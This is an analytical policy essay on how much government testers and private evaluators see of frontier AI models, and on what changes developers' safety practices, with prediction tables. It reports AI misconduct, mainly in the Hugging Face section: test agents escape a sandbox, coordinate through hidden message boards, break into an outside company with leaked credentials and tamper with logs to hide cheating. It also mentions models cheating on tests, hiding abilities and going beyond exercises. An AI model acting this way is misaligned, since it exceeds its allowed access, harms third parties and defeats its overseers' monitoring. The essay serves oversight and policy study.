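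Others complain that the government is in effect licensing models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray argued more mildly that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that companies outside them may face informal pressure. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments if they hand a model to an American spy agency.

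The government's conduct partly supports these critics. After it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, officials worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The controls would have given developers good reason to cooperate, whatever the order said about licensing.

The order does not create a licensing system, because it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a product. Open-weight developers seem to be outside the framework, and there is no public record of officials using it to block a release. Anthropic also kept its restrictions on military use and went to court, which suggests that a large company can still refuse some government demands, though with consequences.

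The present arrangement is less transparent and predictable for companies than licensing. The Atomic Energy Commission was often secretive, but a company that wanted to build a reactor could read the licensing rules, and opponents could question the agency's experts at hearings. An AI developer faces a classified threshold, a framework that few people have read, and the possibility that a different department will restrict its model anyway.

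## What the record predicts for government access to model internals

The 2026 executive order allows officials to test a nearly finished model for 30 days, which shows them how it behaves. To learn why it behaves that way, or what it might do in untested conditions, they may need access to model internals: the weights, activations, hidden reasoning, training records and safeguard designs. Companies in most of the earlier partnerships also had information they could withhold, so those cases give some idea of how much officials will see and whom they will be able to tell.

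| Case | Legal form | What officials saw | Who could refuse | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, 1997 | CRADA | Nearly everything, since federal scientists did much of the work | Either side, before signing | Papers, patents and the main terms |
| Taxol, 1991 | CRADA | Trial data, mostly from NIH trials; no evidence behind the price | The company | Commercial terms, once the company agreed |
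| DuPont's mice, 1998–99 | Memoranda of understanding | Nothing confidential | DuPont | The agreements |
| Myriad's gene data | Exclusive patent licence | Findings until 2004, then nothing | Myriad | Results that clinics handed over |
| Genetic engineering, 1980 | Voluntary scheme | Production plans and a few factories | Any company without NIH grants | Notices, but not the plans |
| Reactor cooling, to 1973 | Licence, plus government laboratories | Designs, calculations and the laboratories' own experiments | Nobody who wanted a licence | A good deal, after a press story and hearings |
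| Nuclear operators' institute | Industry body sharing with the regulator | Incident reports and plant evaluations | The industry, unless the regulator used its powers | Almost nothing |
| Airline safety data | Voluntary pool beside compulsory reports | Crew reports, flight recordings and radar data | Airlines, for the voluntary part | NASA's database, and more after a fatal collision |
| Cyber threat exchange | Voluntary, under a protective statute | Traces of attacks, but not the weaknesses behind them | Any company | Almost nothing |
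| Commercial crew | Fixed-price certification contracts | Data, tests and staff, within limits | The company, beyond the contract | A redacted report after the 2024 failure |
| CAISI's testing | Secret memoranda | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | The developer | Two reports on unreleased American models |
| Los Alamos | Partnership with OpenAI | The weights of o3, for scientific use | OpenAI | Announcements |
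| Nuclear classifier | Partnership with Anthropic | Claude's answers and the classifier's scores | Either side | Anthropic's account |
| Framework of August 2026 | Executive order | Nearly finished models, for up to 30 days | The developer | No official text or results |

### Buyers, certifiers and partners

Officials have usually seen more when a company needed their approval. Reactor makers had to show the Atomic Energy Commission their calculations because it could refuse a licence. NASA had little say over Boeing's and SpaceX's designs while it only shared their development costs, and much more once it had to certify the spacecraft.

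Buying a product gave the government much less insight into how models work. The Pentagon supplies chatbots to more than 1.7 million people without any evident right to see how the chatbots work. Los Alamos has o3's weights but, as far as is publicly known, uses the model much as other customers do.

The lithography agreement fits this pattern worst. The Energy Department wasn't buying or certifying anything, but it saw nearly everything because its own scientists did much of the work. Other agencies had access but made poor use of it. NASA never looked at the simulator data that Boeing's contract entitled it to see, and the FAA's reviewers did not treat its radar records of close encounters near Reagan National as a warning.

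So an agency probably needs the power to withhold something the company wants, a written right to inspect, and staff with time to use it. On frontier models, American agencies mostly lack the power to withhold. The June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Export controls can block a launch, as Anthropic discovered, but they don't include a right to inspect.

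### Secrecy as the price of cooperation

Companies that could refuse to share information often asked for confidentiality, and usually got it. The NIH let genetic engineering firms check whether it would keep their documents confidential before they submitted them. The nuclear operators' institute shared its findings with the regulator on the condition that the regulator not publish them. Even the basic terms of CAISI's memoranda are secret.

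But agencies have also kept safety information secret when oversight was mandatory. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed every reactor and still withheld its accident study. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out this law will matter well beyond the state.

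Some voluntary arrangements have been fairly open. The NIH published its agreements with DuPont, though it had learned nothing confidential. The UK AI Security Institute is a better example. It depends on developers' goodwill just as CAISI does, but publishes more of what it finds. Much of CAISI's silence since June is therefore due to a White House decision, and the companies may not have asked for it.

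### Who gets to hear

Agencies often did not share what they learned. The FAA, for example, had no process for telling helicopter operators when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm. CAISI can tell a developer about a weakness in its model, but no one is required to warn competitors whose models have the same weakness.

Information spread best when someone had the job of passing it on. The nuclear operators' institute sends warnings to every plant, and NASA staff remove pilots' names from their reports before publishing them. The approach behind the nuclear classifier may also spread, since Anthropic planned to share it with other developers.

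Even close allies have had trouble sharing access to frontier models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October report in the Telegraph that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had since dropped the request. While the request was in place, the British had no contract or law to appeal to.

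The security agencies' reviews have a further weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director has authority over the classified standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on money from the developers, assess the standards. These centres include MITRE, which already holds the airlines' pooled data.

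### Seven levels of access

In the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers will miss rare failures if they can only type questions and read answers. Being able to study and alter the network would let them attack it harder and explain more of what they find. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the company had built the model.

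A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, supports them. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model only through an ordinary interface, failed. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from one contest with one planted flaw.

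Any agency can test a released model through ordinary use, which shows what the public can get out of it. Such tests can prove that the model gives dangerous answers, but finding none proves little, because somebody else may ask a better question.

Access to a model without its safeguards shows testers what it could do for someone who got past them. CAISI and the British institute have both had this kind of access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs of the British institute's hacking tests. A tester using the public version might have seen only refusals.

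Access to a model's hidden reasoning helps a tester tell whether the model can't do something or is pretending it can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A model can leave things out of its written reasoning, so finding no sign of cheating or deliberate underperformance there is weaker evidence than finding one.

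For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. The closest publicly recorded equivalent for a government is the British institute's access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor.

Internal activations are the numbers a network computes while it works on an answer. They can represent things the model never writes down, such as the possibility that it is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that suppressing the activations linked to this possibility made the model misbehave more often in some tests. A tester who saw only the model's answers and reasoning could have overestimated how well it behaved. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has described having access to the activations of a closed American model.

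A tester with the weights can retrain the model and see which abilities come back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. This tampering also gave a conservative estimate of how well attacks made through ordinary prompts would work. CAISI can run such tests on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Los Alamos could technically run them on o3, though it has described only scientific use.

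Records of training and testing let a reviewer check a company's account. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, noticed that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

Gathering records for an outside reviewer can be useful even before the reviewer reads them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No government has publicly said it has records like these from an American developer.

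Staff inside the company can find out which records exist, while an outsider has to know what to ask for and trust that the model under test is the one the company uses. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment team. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. No government employee is known to have such a post at a frontier developer. The nearest precedent is probably NASA's placement of engineers with Boeing's software team after Starliner's failed first flight.

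For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from drafts and other material that Anthropic chose to share. A year later, it had desks on site. The deepest access to a frontier developer that anyone has described therefore belongs to a private nonprofit, which a company can choose to invite or stop inviting.

### What METR could and could not establish

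Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic's reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit most kinds of harm.

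Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

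This is about what one would expect from reading a report. Outsiders can test what a model can do, and there is plenty of public evidence on it. A written summary cannot settle whether a model hides its goals, because that is a question about its internals and training. The reassurance is also short-lived, because it rests on limits that each new model pushes back.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could report this conclusion, but readers can't judge the examples for themselves.

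Sixteen days later METR published a much deeper study, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, or 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

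That finding is more specific and less comfortable than the October review could offer, but the public has less evidence to check it against. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, which is more than CAISI seems able to do at present.

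Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that better access will not fix two problems. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Experts with full access may still disagree, and nobody else can weigh their arguments without the evidence. On this view, access is worth much more when some of what reviewers see is made public.

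### The risk of theft

The strongest reason not to give governments model weights is that somebody might steal them. Every additional copy needs guarding, and a company cannot recall a stolen one. A thief can also train away the safeguards. If the model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the damage could begin within days.

Governments may not be safer custodians than companies. In 2017 hackers published tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks one of the tools helped spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Attackers also target small evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May it saw attackers probing its systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

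Testers can study a model's weights without taking a copy. A company can run a tester's code on its own machines, record the activations or retrain a copy of the model, and let the tester leave with only the results. That covers nearly everything a tester would want weights for. The Los Alamos case also shows that a company will give a copy to an institution it trusts to guard it.

Better hardware would help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data even while they are in use, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Some of the people behind the ranking disclosed that they work for a company that sells AI security services. Experts still want both items to be developed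 or adopted, so testers cannot count on them yet.

On-site testing also has a drawback, because testers have to rely on the company's equipment and on what the company tells them. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Keeping the weights on site also doesn't stop testers from learning confidential information. Someone who has read the training records knows things that a rival would pay for, and Anthropic's redactions concerned this kind of information.

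The objection is decisive against sending every new model's weights to an office of thirty people at NIST, but it is a poor reason to refuse that office a supervised test on the company's own machines. The harder arguments will probably be over training records, where special hardware and locked storage don't solve the problem.

### Predictions

The record suggests that agencies will get more of what developers have already shown to METR, and that most of it will stay private. The percentages below are rough because the earlier cases are few and differ in many ways. Each prediction runs to 31 December 2027 unless the table gives another date.

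| Prediction | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither CAISI nor the British institute holds the weights of a closed American model for safety testing | 90% | A government or developer discloses such a copy |
| A national laboratory or security agency receives the weights of a closed model newer than o3, to use rather than to study | 80% | No announcement or credible report of one |
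| CAISI or the British institute publishes findings from the raw reasoning of a closed model that it tested before release | 65% | No such findings appear |
| CAISI publishes detailed results for fewer than five unreleased American models during 2027 | 85% | Five or more reports |
| At least two developers besides Anthropic give a private evaluator employee-like access | 70% | One or none does |
| No US government employee has that kind of access for safety work | 85% | An agency or developer announces such a post |
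| No federal agency routinely tests models before developers use them internally | 75% | A standing arrangement for such tests |
| The White House has not published its August 2026 testing framework by 30 June 2027 | 65% | Official publication of the text |

Access to models' hidden reasoning is the most likely next step for governments because developers have already shared it with an outsider and it is only text. Developers mainly worry that rivals could train their own models on it, and letting testers read it on the company's premises addresses most of that concern.

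Private evaluators will probably gain access to model internals faster than officials because a company can choose its evaluator and agree on redactions in advance. Anthropic notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The prediction about the framework is the least certain, because a lawsuit or a change of mind could lead to the text's publication at any time. CBS News found that it was still unpublished in September.

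Officials could gain access to internal models without a new law if they had something to trade. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them. They want developers to share their internal tests and safety measures with government agencies, and suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return. The lithography companies accepted a similar bargain because the laboratories had expertise the companies could not get elsewhere.

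An accident or a statute could overturn most of the predictions in the table. If Congress gives an agency the power to block a model's release, the experience of nuclear power and spaceflight suggests that the agency will see training records or the company's internal test results within two years of the law taking effect. If it still sees only finished models by then, those industries were a poor guide to frontier AI.

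## What the record predicts for influence over developers' safety practices

Officials can know a great deal about a company's product without changing it. NASA knew that Starliner's thrusters might overheat and still flew a crew on it, and the FAA had years of radar data on the helicopters near Reagan National. Officials can also change a product they know less about, as when the nuclear weapons agency improved Anthropic's safeguards without seeing Claude's weights. So even if governments gain access to model internals, developers may not change their safety practices much.

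### What made companies change

The lithography, Taxol and DuPont agreements are little help here because nobody used them to ask for safer practices. In the cases below, at least one side wanted something made safer.

| Case | Did safety practice change? | Approval or money to withhold | Threat of law | Recent accident | Shared reputation | Checker separate from promoter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
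| Genetic engineering firms, 1980s | Some: better containment, a few delays | Weak | Fading | No | Some | No |
| Reactor cooling, 1971–73 | Yes: temperature limits, power cuts | Yes | Law already in force | No, but failed tests | Little | No |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Probably | Yes, through the regulator | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes |
| Airline safety team | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Partly |
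| Gene therapy reports, 1999–2001 | Yes: overdue reports arrived | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Cyber threat exchange | No sign of it | No | No | Many, mostly kept quiet | Little | No |
| SpaceX's capsule | Yes: new turbines, parachutes | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Advisory panel only |
| Boeing's capsule | Software in 2020, thrusters only after 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Advisory panel only |
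| CAISI and the British institute, 2025 | Yes: quick fixes | No | Little | No | Some | Partly |
| Nuclear classifier | Yes: a new filter | No | Little | No | Some | Yes |

Companies made the most expensive changes when an agency could refuse them something. Reactor owners ran their reactors at lower power because the Atomic Energy Commission controlled their licences, and SpaceX redesigned its turbines because NASA could refuse to fly. NASA could also have refused Boeing, which flew with doubtful thrusters anyway, so the power to refuse does little if officials are reluctant to use it. Some genetic engineering firms accepted delays although the NIH could not punish them, but they wanted its approval to reassure patients and courts, which gave the agency a weaker form of leverage.

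Even without such leverage, officials got results when they told a company something it did not know. The ChatGPT Agent fix and the nuclear classifier both came about this way, and neither cost much nor delayed a product. Voluntary partnerships seem to be good at providing this kind of help but poor at getting a company to give up something it wants.

Most of the larger changes in safety practice followed accidents. Accidents also change practice without any partnership, so it is easy to credit a partnership with changes that fear caused. An accident influences other companies only if they hear about it and feel exposed, and hacked companies mostly keep quiet.

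There is more evidence that the threat of a law gets companies to join voluntary schemes than that it changes what they do after joining. Both OpenAI and the genetic engineering industry backed voluntary schemes when they faced stricter bills.

Peer pressure worked best among nuclear operators, who shared liability for accidents and feared that one disaster would close every plant. Even there, Peach Bottom's managers ignored their peers until the regulator shut the plant.

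Separating the body that checks safety from the one that promotes the technology has the weakest support as a direct cause. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and still imposed limits on them, but only after its scientists' doubts had reached the newspapers and licensing boards. Separation may therefore affect how soon a problem gets attention more than whether it does.

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes that tend to occur together, and all five were present at the operators' institute. These are also the well-documented cases, and crashes, lawsuits and audits produce documents. A partnership that quietly made a company more careful would have left little trace, so accidents probably look more important here than they are. There is also no record of what these companies would have done without the partnerships. Only the study of DuPont's mice had a proper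 comparison group, and it measured citations rather than safety.

### What the government could withhold from AI developers

The NIH's influence over universities came from research grants, but grants give the government almost no influence over companies that pay for their own research. Contracts give it more. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A customer can make safety a condition of sale, as NASA eventually did. So far, the Pentagon has instead used its buying power to press Anthropic for looser restrictions.

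Export controls are the strongest tool anyone has used, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The Commerce Department also licenses exports of advanced chips, which matters to developers that want data centres in certain foreign countries. It has no similar control over chips they buy for use in the United States.

Energy could give the government leverage over developers, because data centres need a lot of power quickly and the Energy Department has offered land for them at several of its sites. The department could ask for safety testing in return, as Stix and colleagues have proposed. But an administration in a hurry to build has little reason to add conditions.

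Liability may have the most influence on developers' safety practices. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability can also give force to voluntary standards, as it did to the NIH's genetic engineering guidelines, and a court could treat the AI industry's published promises the same way.

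Congress could instead protect developers from lawsuits if they accept outside testing. The 2015 cybersecurity law is a warning for such a deal because it protected companies without requiring anything in return.

CAISI tests the models but controls none of these levers. According to NIST, one aim of CAISI's May 2026 agreements was "driving voluntary product improvements," which CAISI's staff can pursue only through persuasion.

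### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known accident at a frontier developer is a fair test of how much those agreements matter. Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a prototype it never meant to release. It ran the tests with some safeguards switched off, in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

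The AI agents found flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. The agents used Artifactory to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials accidentally exposed online to get into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

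Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, analysed it largely with its own AI tools and published an account on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own monitoring flagged different activity by its agents on 19 July. The company made the connection on 20 July, when it tried to warn Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. It told the public on 21 July.

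OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were communicating through Artifactory, and the staff decided to let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and within a day the agents had made a new message board. As at Reagan National, people had recorded the danger, but nobody with the authority to act understood what it meant.

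Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it published its account, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after somebody had notified the FBI. In its report's account of the initial response, OpenAI lists lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected companies, but no federal agency. It is unclear when OpenAI first told CAISI.

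On the night of 9 July, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, an agent built on the unreleased prototype broke through the sandbox's network controls. This shows the limits of pre-release testing, since government testers could have evaluated GPT-5.6 thoroughly and learned nothing about the incident.

OpenAI investigated itself, and CrowdStrike checked the main findings. OpenAI also gave access to two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR (2026), the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They left out most of the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own computers.

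The Decoder reported that METR afterwards called for independent investigations of root causes, in which outsiders could search the training data for similar behaviour. An aviation investigator would expect at least that much access and would not need the airline's invitation.

OpenAI shut down the prototype, stopped training it and restricted access to its weights. It also cut back internet access from its research computers, moved risky code into stronger sandboxes and extended its monitoring of models' hidden reasoning to training and testing. Staff now aim to hear of a serious warning within 30 minutes, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30. OpenAI was still building the tools to stop tests when nobody responds, although CyberScoop described the pause as automatic.

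OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it makes that claim in hindsight, having tuned the system after learning what to look for. Still, halting a model's training is a much bigger step than any developers have credited to CAISI or its British counterpart.

Nothing public suggests that a government partner asked for these changes. Most of them resulted from a very public accident and a victim that could identify the credentials. The export controls that had affected Anthropic a month earlier may have encouraged OpenAI to be frank, though that is a guess.

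### Pressure from other developers

Other companies also reacted. Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed an AI security alliance in late July, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), and by early August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

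On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

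On paper this resembles the nuclear operators' institute, but AI developers do not share the cost of one another's accidents as the operators did. A few weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, OpenAI launched a competing model. An AI accident may one day hurt the whole industry, but so far one developer's trouble has looked more like an opportunity for its rivals.

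Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can also push developers toward safer practices. The company asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei writes that those employers then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for visible and fairly cheap practices, but Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it, and the effect would do little to make a company accept a delay that lost it its lead.

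### Legal duties in California and Europe

A law applies even to companies that would rather not take part. Meta was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, almost certainly covers it. Since January 2026, the act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and tell a state office about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for these companies.

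The Hugging Face break-in fits the act's definition of an incident poorly. As enacted, most of the definition's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to elicit that, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with their logs to hide cheating, so a lawyer could argue either side. The reporting duty needs a better definition, because the current one may not cover the most serious accident so far.

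California did have another remedy, and on 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court could order changes or damages, but probably not soon.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. Signatories that develop the riskiest models must assess and reduce severe risks, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a prototype that never leaves the company.

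There is little evidence yet that either law has changed what developers do. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many rivals already did. The act is therefore useful mainly because a developer in a hurry can no longer quietly drop those practices. Most of the large developers had published a safety framework before the act, so publishing one in 2026 is poor evidence of the act's effect.

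Congress could mandate testing that achieves little. One proposed federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's staffing. CAISI has about thirty people, so the requirement would not be very strong.

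### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. His follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can speed up its own development, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

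Anthropic had already published a more detailed framework in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As The Decoder summarises it, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Congress could override state laws only with rules at least as strict.

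These ideas match the record fairly well. The power to block training would give a government the kind of leverage that reactor regulators had. Assigned evaluators would fix the main weakness of METR's position at Anthropic, which is that the company can withdraw the invitation. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed its own inspectors at the plants, and the owners could not remove them.

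Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. In October he had objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier. He argued that this threshold would eventually catch most start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist with an interest in start-ups, but his objection to the threshold is sound. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that covers a handful of companies today will cover many more in a few years. Congress could fix this by adding a revenue test, as California did for its heaviest duties.

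Critics who want regulation share part of the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

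The charge is strongest against the rules Anthropic already follows. It has embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so making both compulsory would burden it less than its rivals. The charge is much weaker against the waiting period, which would bind whichever company had the strongest model, and against the power to block training, since Anthropic has already lost sales because of a government order. The history suggests that some industry influence is unavoidable. The NIH relied on Eli Lilly's knowledge of fermentation until it had its own experts. Congress could reduce CAISI's dependence on developers by funding more staff.

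### Predictions

Developers will probably keep fixing the flaws that government testers show them, and will keep deciding for themselves when to train and release models. The estimates below run to 31 December 2027 and are rough, for the same reasons that the causes are hard to separate.

| Prediction | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publicly credits CAISI or the British institute with finding a specific weakness that it then fixed | 90% | No such credit during 2027 |
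| No developer says that it cancelled a release, or delayed one by more than 30 days, on CAISI's advice alone | 90% | A company or official describes such a case |
| A developer discloses another break-in by its own agents at an outside organisation | 85% | No new disclosure |
| No federal statute lets an agency block the training or release of a frontier model on safety grounds | 80% | Such a law takes effect |
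| No federal statute requires frontier developers to accept outside testing | 65% | Such a law takes effect |
| At least one of the accord's six signatories publishes no outside assessment of its internal controls | 75% | All six publish one |
| A court, settlement or regulator in California or the EU obliges a developer to change how it tests, contains or monitors frontier models | 45% | No such order or settlement |

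The predictions about Congress are the least certain. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders want a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. A compulsory test without a power to block seems the most likely compromise, so the figure for a law with that power is lower. An accident that killed people would make both laws much more likely, as Three Mile Island and the crashes of 1996 did for changes that industry and regulators had put off.

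The prediction about CAISI's advice is the best test of the reasoning behind the others. CAISI has nothing to withhold from developers, so one that gave up a month of sales at CAISI's request would be doing what hardly any company in the earlier cases did. If that happens two or three times by the end of 2027, with no order or lawsuit in the background, persuasion works better on AI developers than it did on reactor makers or drug companies, and the case for giving an agency the power to block models is weaker than it looks now.
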